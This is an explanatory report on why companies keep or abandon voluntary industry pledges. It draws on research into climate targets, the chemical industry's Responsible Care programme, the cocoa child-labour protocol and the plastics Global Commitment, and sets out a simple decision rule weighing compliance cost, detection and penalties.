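# Why Companies Keep Some Industry Pledges and Abandon Others, and What This Means for AI Safety Commitments

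## What an industry pledge is and what makes a company keep one

An industry pledge is a public promise by a company or an industry group to do something the law does not require. Cement makers have promised to burn less fuel, chemical companies to release fewer toxic substances and, since 2023, AI companies to test their models for dangerous abilities. Governments often welcome such promises, and sometimes ask for them, because a new regulation tends to require a long and expensive fight. Much of the research on pledges concerns the environment, where American state and federal agencies have run perhaps 200 voluntary programmes and European governments more than 300, according to *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016).

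The word "public" matters in the definition because outsiders can't object when a company drops a resolution it made privately. Ahmed and Segerson (2006), in *Collective Voluntary Agreements and the Production of Less Polluting Products*, modelled an industry whose members jointly agree to clean up their product range. They found that the agreement can benefit both the firms and the environment, but only because the firms commit publicly, which gives them a reason to keep the agreement.

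### One company, one industry, or a deal with government

The simplest pledge comes from a single company. In *From Polluters to Protectors*, a 2023 law article on corporate environmental commitments, Wang defines such a pledge as a commitment beyond legal requirements that the company itself develops, carries out and monitors. McDonald's, for example, replaced its Styrofoam "clamshell" boxes with paper packaging. Because the company making such a pledge controls the whole process, outsiders often have only its own disclosures to rely on.

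An industry code binds a group of companies, usually through their trade association. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998), a survey for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), cites a United Nations inventory of 88 environmental codes worldwide. The chemical industry accounted for 44 of them, and 40 of those belonged to Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada in 1984. Most codes set qualitative goals and made no provision for monitoring or sanctions.

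Industry codes with the same name can differ greatly. Canadian chemical companies adopted theirs when they feared new legislation after a series of major accidents. From 1993, a four-person team assessed each plant, and two of its members came from outside the industry, including one from the local community. The French chemical industry faced no such threat when it adopted its version, which only recommended codes of practice and relied on members to report on themselves. Both associations could expel a member that did not comply, though by 1998 the Canadian one had never done so.

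In a negotiated agreement, government and industry settle the terms together. The government usually promises not to introduce a new law or tax as long as the industry meets its target. Börkey and Lévêque put the number of these agreements in the European Union at more than 300, two thirds of them in Germany and the Netherlands. The German constitution does not allow the government to sign such agreements, so nearly all the German ones were non-binding. In the Netherlands, each participating firm signed its own civil-law contract, and the authorities eventually wrote the firm's pollution targets into its operating licence. The Dutch agreements are a borderline case of a pledge, because firms could decline to sign but those that signed could be taken to civil court.

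In other schemes, a public agency writes the terms and companies only choose whether to join. The best-known is 33/50, which the US Environmental Protection Agency launched in the early 1990s. It was named for its goals of cutting releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995, both from 1988 levels. Much of the statistical evidence on voluntary promises comes from such government schemes, so it may not apply as well to promises that companies write for themselves.

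### Kept, missed, weakened, disappeared

Follow-through means doing what the company pledged, by the original deadline and on the terms first announced. A company can fall short by missing the target, by weakening the pledge before the deadline, or by letting the deadline pass without ever reporting the outcome. Weakening a pledge can mean moving the deadline, narrowing the scope, or replacing a cut in total emissions with a cut per unit of output.

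Many companies don't report whether they kept a pledge. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, traced 1,041 companies that had told CDP, a large voluntary disclosure platform, that they would cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They found that 633 (61 percent) reported success, 88 (8.5 percent) reported failure, and 320 (31 percent) had not disclosed an outcome by 2021.

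Of the companies that reported, about 12 percent failed, but the rate for the whole group is almost certainly higher. Some of the vanished targets were for cuts in total emissions, and the researchers could check these against emissions data the companies still disclosed. They found that 63 percent would have been missed. If the same share held for all 320 companies whose targets vanished, roughly 290 of the 1,041 companies, or 28 percent, fell short. This is a rough extrapolation, since companies with other kinds of target may have done better or worse.

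Some of the silent companies had replaced the 2020 target with a more ambitious one that had a later date. On the strict definition that still isn't follow-through, because the company did not do what it first announced, but it differs from quietly giving up. Outsiders have trouble telling the two apart. In Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), Lu said that the researchers' data agreement with CDP prevents them from naming the companies.

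### Keeping a pledge and changing anything

People often confuse whether a company kept its pledge with whether the pledge had an additional effect, meaning a change beyond what would have happened without it. Suppose a company would have cut its emissions by 10 percent without a pledge. If it pledges to halve them and cuts them by 40 percent, it misses its target, but the pledge may have accounted for 30 percentage points of the cut. If it pledges only a 10 percent cut and achieves that, it keeps its pledge, but the pledge has no additional effect.

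German industry came close to the second case. In 1995 its associations promised to cut fuel consumption by up to 20 percent from 1987 levels by 2005, and by 2000 they had met most of their commitments. *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, a Resources article drawn from a book of case studies, reports that cement, the only industry with long enough records for a comparison, improved its fuel efficiency at about the same yearly rate under the pledge as over the previous two decades. Critics had predicted this. Börkey and Lévêque note that energy efficiency had improved by 1.8 percent a year between 1970 and 1993, while the agreement called for an average of 1.2 percent.

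Some pledges do have an effect. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, includes an estimate that Dutch agreements, together with the subsidies and other measures around them, accounted for between a quarter and a half of the energy savings in Dutch manufacturing. By that estimate, at least half of the savings would have happened anyway.

It is hard to measure how much a pledge adds to what companies would have done anyway, because companies that sign differ from those that do not. Companies that were already improving have more reason to sign, so a simple comparison makes the pledge look more effective than it is. This distortion is known as a selection effect. *Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026), the newest attempt to get around it, studied promises to reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by around mid-century. In its sample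 of 1,972 companies, the number with such a promise rose from 70 to 1,236 between 2019 and 2024. The paper matched adopters with similar companies that had made no such promise and compared how each group changed over time. Emissions mostly moved in the right direction after adoption, but the estimates were too imprecise to show a large or immediate cut. Companies with stronger climate management were more likely to adopt a target, and some of the management improvements that accompanied adoption had begun before the announcement.

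### Six features and a decision rule

Six features may separate the pledges that companies keep from those that they abandon.

- A quantified target has a measure, a starting point, a scope and a date, so that an outsider can tell whether the company met it.
- Third-party verification is a check of the company's performance by a body that the company does not control.
- Compliance cost is what the company spends or gives up to keep the pledge.
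- A market reward is the extra revenue, cheaper capital or better reputation that a company gains by keeping it.
- Competitor coverage is the share of an industry's output that the same pledge binds, and where it is low, rivals can free-ride, enjoying the benefits of the pledge without bearing its cost.
- A regulatory backstop is a law already in force, or a credible threat of one, that applies if the pledge fails.

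Economists first worked out how these combine in the case of a simpler promise. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm will deliver the quality it promised if no court can force it to. In their model, a firm that cheats gains once, but all customers then learn of it, and the firm can never again sell them anything whose quality they cannot check before buying.

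Suppose an honest firm earns H in every period, where H is income above the costs that the firm could recover by leaving the business, and a cheat earns D in a single period. At an interest rate r, the honest firm's income is worth H/r today and the cheat's is worth D/(1 + r), so honesty pays as long as D/H is smaller than (1 + r)/r. At 5 percent interest that limit is 21, so the firm keeps its promise unless one period of cheating brings in more than 21 times what an honest period does. A firm in perfect competition has an H of zero, so it has nothing to lose and always cheats. Klein and Leffler concluded that a firm needs a profit margin worth protecting before anyone can rely on its promises.

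Pledges are harder to sustain than promises about quality. A customer can taste a bad hamburger but cannot taste the emissions behind it, so a breach may never come to light. Rivals who made no promise can undercut the company that did. On the other side, a law may punish the breach. Putting these in gives a rule of thumb, under which a company keeps its pledge when

C + (1 − k)S ≤ M + p(R + L)

All amounts are in the same units, such as millions of dollars over the life of the pledge. C is the compliance cost, excluding sales lost to rivals. S is the sales the company would lose to rivals if the pledge bound none of them, and k is competitor coverage, from 0 to 1, so (1 − k)S is the sales lost to rivals the pledge doesn't bind. M is the market reward. The last term covers the consequences of breaking the pledge, where p is the chance that somebody sees the breach and can prove it, R is the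 damage to the company's reputation, and L is its legal loss.

| Feature | Term it moves | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantified target | p | Raises it, because a vague promise gives nobody a breach to prove |
| Third-party verification | p | Raises it, because outsiders no longer depend on the company's own account |
| Low compliance cost | C | Lowers it |
| Market reward | M, and partly R | Raises M, and gives the company more goodwill to lose |
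| Competitor coverage | k | Raises it, which shrinks (1 − k)S |
| Regulatory backstop | L, sometimes k | Raises L; a law that binds every firm also sets k to 1 |

Theoretical models support the less obvious entries. In *Collective voluntary agreements to eliminate polluting products*, Ahmed and Segerson (2011) showed that an agreement can leave every firm better off, including those that don't sign, but that firms are still tempted to free-ride. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) modelled agreements that companies join because a legislature is ready to act if they don't.

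### A worked example

For a company with C = 10, S = 8, k = 0.25, M = 2, p = 0.1 and R + L = 40, keeping the pledge costs 10 plus three quarters of 8, or 16. The reward for keeping it plus the expected penalty avoided is 2 plus a tenth of 40, or 6. The company drops the pledge because 16 is more than 6. The table shows the effect of changing one or two terms at a time.

| Case | Cost of keeping | Reward plus expected penalty | Result |
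| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 16 | 6 | Dropped |
| p rises to 0.5 | 16 | 22 | Kept |
| C falls to 4 | 10 | 6 | Dropped |
| k rises to 1 | 10 | 6 | Dropped |
| C falls to 4 and k rises to 1 | 4 | 6 | Kept |

The rule and its numbers illustrate the logic and are not estimates for any real company. In this example, better detection alone is enough to make the company keep its pledge if p rises above 0.35. Making the pledge cheaper or covering the whole industry is not enough alone, but doing both is. Heavier penalties could also be enough, but with a one-in-ten chance of exposure they would have to rise from 40 to 140. Because p multiplies R and L, neither detection nor penalties have any effect without the other.

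M includes only the reward that depends on keeping the pledge. It excludes praise for the announcement, which the company gets whether or not it follows through. In the data on 2020 emissions targets, the visible rewards came when companies announced their targets, and there was hardly any penalty later for missing them. A company in that situation has good reason to make a pledge but only a weak reason to keep it.

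A low C makes a company likely to keep its pledge, but it also makes the pledge unlikely to change what the company does. If a company promises only what it already planned to do, C is zero. If the pledge also puts no sales at risk, the company keeps it even when every term on the right-hand side is zero. The German cement makers may have been close to this case. A high rate of follow-through across an industry can therefore result from strong incentives or easy promises, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

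The rule also assumes that a company decides by weighing gains and losses. Klein and Leffler's model similarly assumes that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, but real managers vary. Coglianese and Nash describe research on Performance Track, a US programme for facilities that promised to go beyond environmental law. Members differed from non-members in how strongly their managers supported joining and in how far the organisation saw environmental excellence as part of its identity. In the rule, such convictions have the same effect as increasing M, but a company can lose them when the people who hold them leave.

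Companies also make this calculation more than once. C and S are forecasts at signing, and by the time the pledge falls due, a new technology may have made it cheap to keep or a new rival may have made it ruinous. Most chief executives who signed a pledge for 2050 will no longer be in charge when the date arrives.

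## Targets with a number and a date

A quantified target raises p, the chance in the rule of thumb that somebody sees a breach and can prove it. Nobody can prove that a company broke a promise to "do more for the climate", because nobody can say how much more would have been enough. Tonello (2026) reported in *Emission Impossible* that 84 percent of the large American companies in the S&P 500 disclosed a climate target in 2025, compared with 34 percent of the Russell 3000, an index that also includes much smaller firms. Tonello considers many of these targets at risk.

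### Turning a vague promise into a checkable one

Take an invented drinks company that promises to "reduce the environmental impact of our packaging". A slightly lighter bottle cap in one country would be enough to keep that promise. The company could instead promise this:

*Company A will cut the virgin plastic (plastic made from new raw material) in all the packaging it sells worldwide from 100,000 tonnes in 2018 to 80,000 tonnes in 2025, and will publish the result by June 2026.*

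This version has five parts, and each of them closes off a way to claim success without delivering it.

| Part | In the example | What the company could do without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure | Tonnes of virgin plastic | Pick whichever figure happened to improve |
| Baseline | 100,000 tonnes in 2018 | Compare itself with its worst year |
| Scope | All packaging sold worldwide | Report only on the brands or countries that did well |
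| Date | 2025 | Stay "on course" forever |
| Named party | Company A | Blame the rest of the industry |

The choice of measure matters because a company can cut its use per unit while its total use rises. Suppose Company A promises to cut virgin plastic per bottle by 20 percent, then sells 30 percent more bottles. It keeps the promise, but its use of virgin plastic rises from 100,000 tonnes to 104,000 (100,000 × 1.3 × 0.8). Climate targets have the same problem. An absolute target limits total emissions, while an intensity target limits emissions per unit of output or sales, so a growing company can meet an intensity target and still emit more every year.

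Baselines are easy to exploit because the company usually picks a starting year that has already passed. *Firm Commitments* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2021) compared companies' direct emissions in their baseline year with those in the two years before and after. It used only years that had ended before the company made its promise, so the company knew all five figures. Emissions were higher in the baseline year than in the surrounding years, and the gap was widest among heavy emitters. A company that measures from a peak year can count reductions that happened before it made the promise.

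Even without any such choice, an early baseline gives a company a head start. The drug company Pfizer's target of a 20 percent emissions cut between 2012 and 2020 was approved in 2015, when three of the eight years had already passed. Abbott Laboratories promised to cut its emissions intensity by 40 percent between 2010 and 2020, and had cut it by 42 percent by 2018. That may reflect real effort or an easy target, and we can't tell which from the percentage alone.

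The fashion industry has a more extreme case. NewClimate Institute (2025), a climate research group, compared the 2030 targets of two clothing companies that had both passed the same outside review. H&M promised a 56 percent cut and backed it by promising to buy only renewable electricity across its supply chain. Shein's target allows its emissions to more than double from their 2021 level. Shein promised to use only renewable energy in its own operations, but 95 percent of its emissions come from elsewhere in its value chain.

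### What happened to the targets for 2020

The emissions targets that ended in 2020 are a good test of what a number and a date achieve, because so many came due at once. Jiang and colleagues traced 1,041 companies, which together produced about 2.5 billion tonnes of direct emissions, roughly 5 percent of the world's yearly total. Of these companies, 633 reported success, 88 reported failure and 320 reported no outcome.

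Lu, Kim and Jiang's *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, an earlier summary of the work, explains how the researchers sorted the companies. They checked the CDP data for the status of each target that ended in 2020. Companies with a failed target counted as failed, and the others that gave a status counted as having achieved their targets. Companies that had set a 2020 target in an earlier year, but for which the researchers could find no outcome in 2020 or later, counted as "disappeared". The 633 successes are therefore based on companies' own reports to CDP.

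Some companies whose targets disappeared set new ones. Columbia News Service cites the airline Finnair as an example of a vanished target. In 2017, Finnair announced that it would cut its emissions intensity by about 17 percent from 2013 levels by 2020. In 2020, its financial statements did not mention that target, but they included new ones to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

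Only 117 of the 320 silent companies had absolute targets that the researchers could check, and 63 percent of those, or 74 companies, would have missed them. The other 43 were apparently on track to succeed but never reported it, so silence is a warning sign but doesn't prove failure. The pandemic could also explain the silence, but Jiang and colleagues concluded that it was not the main reason. If anything, a year of idle factories should have made absolute targets easier to meet.

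Jiang and colleagues found no link between how ambitious a target was and whether the company missed it. One possible explanation is that companies base their targets on what they already expect to achieve, so those that can cut emissions cheaply promise more. Targets were more likely to fail or disappear in high-emission industries, where cuts tend to cost more.

The missed targets drew little public attention. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. In 26 of those reports the company acknowledged falling short, and only 16 used plain words such as "missing". None of the 88 issued a press release about the miss, while 12 releases announced successes. Only three of the misses reached the news media. Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets?* identifies the companies as the delivery company FedEx, the food company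 Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear. All three had first admitted the miss in their own reports. The researchers found no media coverage of the targets that disappeared.

All of these targets had a number and a date, and a database recorded the outcomes of the 88 that failed. Lu and colleagues suggest that a lack of public awareness may explain why companies suffered so little for missing their targets. A target makes a breach provable, but p in the rule stays low if nobody proves it.

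Companies based in common-law countries or in countries with greater press freedom also met their targets more often. Press coverage can't account for much of this difference, since journalists reported only three misses, but fear of coverage might.

Comparisons between countries can mislead because different kinds of companies make promises in each. Bolton and Kacperczyk found that high-emitting companies were less likely to make a commitment in North America and Asia, but not in Europe. They suggest that Europe's long-running carbon market may be part of the reason. If carbon pricing leads companies that struggle to cut emissions to make commitments, a country with a carbon price could have more missed targets even if the price helps companies cut emissions.

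### Do companies with targets cut their emissions?

A company that meets its target may have been on course to do so anyway. Bolton and Kacperczyk's data cover 17,385 listed companies between 2011 and 2019. Of these, 1,957 had declared a commitment through CDP and 455 through the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a body that reviews targets against climate science. In one test, they compared the change in each committing company's direct emissions after its commitment with the change at companies in the same industry with a similar stock-market value.

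In the short run, the companies that committed cut their emissions more than the others did. After three years, the difference was very weak and, if anything, reversed. This change is hard to interpret because the data end in 2019, and more than 300 companies joined SBTi that year. The data can't show what those companies did three years later, so the longer test depends on a smaller group of early joiners.

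The design of the target made a difference. Intensity targets had no statistically significant effect even on emissions intensity, whether one year or three years later, and Bolton and Kacperczyk concluded that such targets were mostly for show. Targets with more distant dates came with smaller cuts. The average promised cut grew from 18.5 percent in 2011 to about 30 percent in 2019, but the time allowed grew from roughly 5 years to more than 11. The promises therefore looked more impressive even though the pace they required fell from about 3.7 percentage points a year to less than 2.8.

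Companies that emitted less than others in their industry, and so had less to cut, were also more likely to commit. A company with direct emissions one standard deviation higher (a typical spread between companies) was 25 percent less likely to make a CDP commitment. This is why the researchers could find that committing companies cut their emissions while emissions from listed companies as a whole barely changed. The published version of *Firm Commitments* keeps both conclusions.

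Bauer, Huber and colleagues (2024) found that American companies that make green pledges later reduce their carbon dioxide emissions. In their review of earlier research, Dietz and Hastreiter report that companies were more likely to meet their targets, or to cut emissions after setting them, when the targets were demanding or covered absolute emissions. They also report that recent studies of SBTi found strong self-selection among participating companies and limited short-term effects. These findings suggest that targets sometimes bring forward cuts at companies that were willing to make them, but there is much weaker evidence that they change the behaviour of the heaviest emitters.

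### Four deadlines for chocolate

A company can measure emissions at its own chimneys, but chocolate makers promised to change what happens on other people's farms. In 2000 and 2001, journalists reported that children were working as slaves on cocoa farms in West Africa, and the US House of Representatives voted for money to develop a "slave free" label for chocolate. The industry instead negotiated a voluntary agreement with Senator Tom Harkin and Representative Eliot Engel, and signed it in September 2001. The Harkin–Engel Protocol had a firm date but no number. By July 2005 the industry was to have standards for certifying that its cocoa was free of the "worst forms of child labour", which an international treaty defines to include slavery, trafficking and hazardous work.

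| Agreed in | Deadline | Promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | July 2005 | Industry-wide standards for certifying cocoa as free of the worst forms of child labour |
| 2005 | July 2008 | A certification system covering half the cocoa-growing areas of Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana |
| 2008 | End of 2010 | A certification system covering all of those areas |
| 2010 | 2020 | A 70 percent cut in the worst forms of child labour in both countries combined |

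Whoriskey and Siegel, in the *Washington Post* in 2019, counted the deadlines of 2005, 2008 and 2010 as missed. The promise changed along with the dates. In 2001, a shopper might have expected a certificate to cover the cocoa in a particular bar. By 2008, "certification" meant a cycle of surveys, public reports and help for affected children across a region, which would not show whether a given bag of beans had been produced without the worst forms of child labor.

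The 2010 version was in some ways the best of the four. It had a percentage and a date, and a large household survey from 2008–09 could serve as a baseline. It was weakest at assigning responsibility. The governments of Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States joined the industry in the plan, and the 70 percent target applied to their combined efforts, so no chocolate company had a share of its own to miss.

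NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, measured the outcome for the US Department of Labor in a 2020 report. The share of children in farming households in the cocoa-growing areas who did hazardous work in cocoa had risen from 30 percent in 2008–09 to 43 percent in 2018–19. A 70 percent cut would have brought it down to 9 percent. NORC estimated that about 1.5 million children were doing such work. These surveys count tasks like carrying heavy loads, using sharp tools and handling farm chemicals, but they are poor at detecting trafficking and forced labour, the abuses that had started the campaign. The measure for even this fairly precise target therefore left out part of what people cared about.

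Cocoa production in the two countries grew by 62 percent over the same decade, which probably drew more children into the work. The World Cocoa Foundation, an industry body, said the people who set the 2020 goal had underestimated how complex the problem was. That may be true, but the industry had first promised to deal with the problem nineteen years earlier. Harkin had left the Senate in 2015, five years before the goal was due.

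### Plastic packaging by 2025

The Global Commitment on plastics had a better design. The Ellen MacArthur Foundation, a British charity that promotes reuse and recycling, launched it in 2018 with the UN Environment Programme. The companies that signed account for 20 percent of the plastic packaging produced worldwide, according to the foundation's *The Global Commitment 2025*. They promised to make all their plastic packaging reusable, recyclable or compostable by 2025. They also promised to eliminate unnecessary packaging and use more recycled plastic and more reusable containers (Packaging Dive, 2025). The foundation published the progress of the group and of each company every year.

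Yearly figures showed well before the deadline that companies were likely to miss their targets. UNEP's *The Global Commitment 2022* (2022) reported that signatories were expected to miss key targets. The same year, with three years left, Recycling Today reported that the foundation thought most of them would almost certainly miss the main one, for reusable, recyclable or compostable packaging. Companies were still falling short in the last report before the deadline, which used 2024 data.

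The signatories had made some progress. Resource Recycling (2025) reported that they had avoided 14 million tonnes of virgin plastic. Ingredients Network's *Pioneers of circular plastic packaging push for new policies* (2025) reported that they had tripled their use of recycled plastic and cut their use of virgin plastic by 6 percent since 2018, or about 1 percent a year. The foundation says that signatories outperformed the wider market on nearly every target that allows a comparison, though part of that lead may be due to which companies chose to sign.

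The foundation's December 2026 report formally closed the 2025 phase (Wright, 2026, *One year in, the 2030 Plastics Agenda is in motion*). The commitment continues to 2030 on different terms. Rachal (2026) explains in *EMF evolves its approach to collective plastic reduction* that brands and retailers now concentrate on cutting virgin plastic, and that each sets goals to suit its own products and reports on them separately. The foundation has also simplified the reporting requirements, hoping to attract more companies.

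The companies reset their target after missing it, but they did so more honestly than most companies whose climate targets vanished, because the results stayed public. Whether the new terms are weaker depends on the goals the companies choose. When each company sets its own goals, it is clear who is responsible for meeting them, which was not the case with the cocoa target. But a company that missed a shared standard can then replace it with one it expects to meet, and the signatories become harder to rank against each other.

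### What a number leaves undone

The cocoa and packaging pledges failed even though their numerical targets made the chance of detecting a breach close to 1. Nobody could seriously argue that child labour had fallen by 70 percent, and the foundation itself predicted the packaging failures. The worked example in the previous section shows how a pledge can fail despite near-certain detection. Keeping the pledge cost that company 16 and the market reward was 2, so even with p = 1 it would break the pledge whenever it stood to lose less than 14 from being caught. That loss may have been small for a chocolate maker, since the goal was collective and no company was assigned a share of it.

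When a pledge has only a final date, journalists and investors also have nothing to check until then. NewClimate Institute argues that headline targets for 2030 have become harder to interpret as the year approaches, because companies don't have to publish the steps they will take to get there. H&M's promise about its suppliers' electricity is useful because outsiders can follow it year by year.

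A number's reliability also depends on who produces it. Carter Sampson and Shawn Shi, accounting researchers at the University of Washington, found evidence that some companies underreport their emissions after a climate scandal. Foster School of Business' *After Climate Scandals, Some Companies Don’t Fix Emissions—They Fix the Numbers* explains that underreporting is tempting because changing the figures is cheaper than cutting the emissions. A precise target can add to that temptation, because a company that falls just short knows exactly how much it would have to hide.

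## Checks by outsiders

Underreporting is harder when someone outside the company checks the figures, so third-party verification should raise p in the rule of thumb. In practice, outsiders check very different things, and many never check whether the company achieved what it promised.

### Four levels of checking

| Level | Who does the checking | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
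| Self-report | The company | A yearly form signed by the chief executive | The company marks its own work |
| Trade-association review | Other firms in the industry | Peer review of chemical companies from 1996 | A bad verdict on one member hurts them all |
| Paid auditor | A separate firm that the company hires | Certificates for environmental management | The auditor wants to keep the client |
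| Independent measurement | Somebody the company neither picks nor pays | Aircraft that measure methane over gas fields | It only works for things an outsider can measure |

A paid auditor counts as a third party because the company doesn't run the auditing firm. But the company chooses the firm and can hire another one next time.

Auditors also differ in what they check. The invented drinks company, for example, promised to cut its virgin plastic from 100,000 tonnes to 80,000. An auditor of its management system would check that it has a written packaging policy, a manager in charge, records of plastic use and a procedure for dealing with problems. The company could pass with its plastic use at 110,000 tonnes, as long as it had recorded the rise and drawn up a plan to reverse it. An auditor of results would add up the tonnes on its invoices for plastic resin.

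### Responsible Care without auditors

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best test of what auditors add, because its American branch ran for more than a decade without them and then made them compulsory. The main US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, started the programme in October 1989 and required every member to join. By then, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990.

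King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that members agreed to six codes with more than 100 management practices, none of which set a pollution level. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by using less office paper. Each year the company assessed its own progress and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but never had.

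A company could therefore do everything it had signed up to do while its plants polluted more. The statistical studies of Responsible Care measure whether the programme had an additional effect on pollution, so they provide little evidence about whether companies did what they had signed up to do.

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which American plants must report their releases of listed chemicals each year. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were from that amount. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996.

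The firms that joined were larger and better known than the others, and they polluted more than was normal for their branch. From 1990 on, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it is weak evidence either way.

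The industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the decade, but the pace picked up after 1990 only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards firms outside it. They also describe membership as a possible "smoke screen", because it makes good and bad firms look alike. If that is right, an unchecked pledge can lower p.

Slow improvement might still reflect the kind of firm that joined. A company with stubborn pollution problems has more reason to seek the programme's advice or benefit from its reputation. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this selection effect with instrumental variables, factors that push a firm to join but don't directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. One of their instruments was based on conditions at the firm's other plants.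 Suppose regulators in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Dow now has more to gain from joining, and if it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant although nothing has changed in Louisiana. The method fails if cleaner technology spreads between a firm's plants, but their statistical tests gave no sign that it had failed.

In a working paper on 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, a simple comparison showed that members' plants released about 20 percent more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than other plants. After the correction, the gap shrank to between 3 and 5 percent and was not significant. The plausible range for the main estimate ran from a 2 percent cut to a 12 percent rise. The version that the two researchers published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants over the same years. In that version, plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care raised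 their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so the increase equaled about four years of average cuts.

The estimate changed so much between the two versions of the study that it deserves little weight. The safer finding is that neither version, nor King and Lenox, found any average improvement from membership. That finding is also uncertain, because plants estimate their own releases for the federal register. If members reported more carefully than other firms, they would look dirtier than they were.

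### What the auditors changed

The association first tried peer review. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, explain that from 1996 members could volunteer to have others verify that they had suitable management systems. The reviewers did not look at emissions or breaches of the law. By 2002 the programme was also becoming redundant, because laws and regulations covered 75 percent of its original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988. The association announced compulsory certification in 2002. Accredited auditing firms would visit each member's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and members would have to renew the certificate every three years. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007.

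The audit requirement makes a better experiment than the start of the programme did, because the association imposed it on all members at about the same time instead of leaving it voluntary. Vidovic and her co-authors could therefore compare the change at members' plants with the change at other chemical plants over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effect of anything that happened across the whole industry, such as a new federal rule.

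Their 2013 draft covered 935 plants. Typical releases of toxic chemicals into the air fell by about 46 percent at members' plants and by about 50 percent at plants outside the programme. Comparing the reductions in pounds can mislead, because members' plants started with higher releases. The average member's plant released about 96,000 pounds more each year than the average outside plant before certification, and 38,000 pounds more afterwards.

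In the published study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions, even after they corrected for the kinds of firm that belong to the programme. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, applied the same design to accidents at 1,136 facilities and found that certification had no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how severe they were.

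Neither study proves that the auditors achieved nothing, and there are several places where a real effect could hide:

- Emissions vary so much from plant to plant that a modest change is hard to see. In the 2013 draft, the main proportional estimate is compatible with anything from a 12 percent cut to a 25 percent rise. Accidents are rarer still, so an even larger effect on them could go unnoticed.
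- The draft counts every member as certified from 2005, though some had until late 2007 to finish. Members also knew from 2002 that auditors were coming, and any cleaning up they did in advance would count as part of the "before" period.
- An auditor may push a plant to keep better records. If reported emissions rise because the reports have become more honest, a real cut could disappear from the data.
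- The emissions study counts pounds released into the air, without weighting them by toxicity. A plant that replaced a very toxic chemical with the same weight of a milder one would show no improvement.

Certification may also have reduced emissions later on. The draft's year-by-year estimates put certified plants' emissions roughly a tenth below expected levels in 2009 and 2010. But the recession and its aftermath could have produced the same pattern if they hit members' plants harder. A small benefit from certification is possible, but these results are hard to reconcile with one large enough to offset the 15.9 percent excess in emissions from the earlier years.

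### Why ISO 14001 looks better

The International Organization for Standardization, which writes technical standards for industry, launched ISO 14001 in 1996. To get the certificate, a plant must review its environmental practices, write an action plan, assign responsibilities and set up a way to correct problems. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) reports that setting up the system and paying for the first audit cost each plant between $25,000 and more than $100,000. As in Responsible Care, the plant doesn't have to cut its pollution to any particular level.

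Toffel (2006), in *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, studied thousands of American manufacturing plants and found that ISO 14001 attracted plants that already performed better than others, and that these plants improved further after they adopted it. Toffel concluded that independent verification may be what earlier voluntary programmes had lacked. The Responsible Care studies suggest the opposite, which is more puzzling because the association modelled its certification on ISO 14001, and members could get a single certificate that covered both.

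The audits are too similar to explain much of the difference in results. The comparisons the studies make probably explain more. An ISO 14001 adopter sets up a management system and brings in an auditor as part of the same project, so any gain may come from either. Responsible Care members had been working with the programme's codes for years when the auditors arrived, so the studies of that programme come closer to isolating the auditor's effect.

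*The Promise of Different Types of Environmental Management Systems for Voluntary Governance* supports this reading. It compared certified and uncertified systems at plants in seven countries. Both kinds were associated with lower use of natural resources, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from having a system at all.

Selection effects matter too, since a manager who is about to install cleaner equipment has a good reason to apply for a certificate. Toffel tried to account for this by comparing adopters with similar plants, but no comparison group can match plants on their managers' plans. The size and significance of the results varied substantially with the comparison group and the measure of performance.

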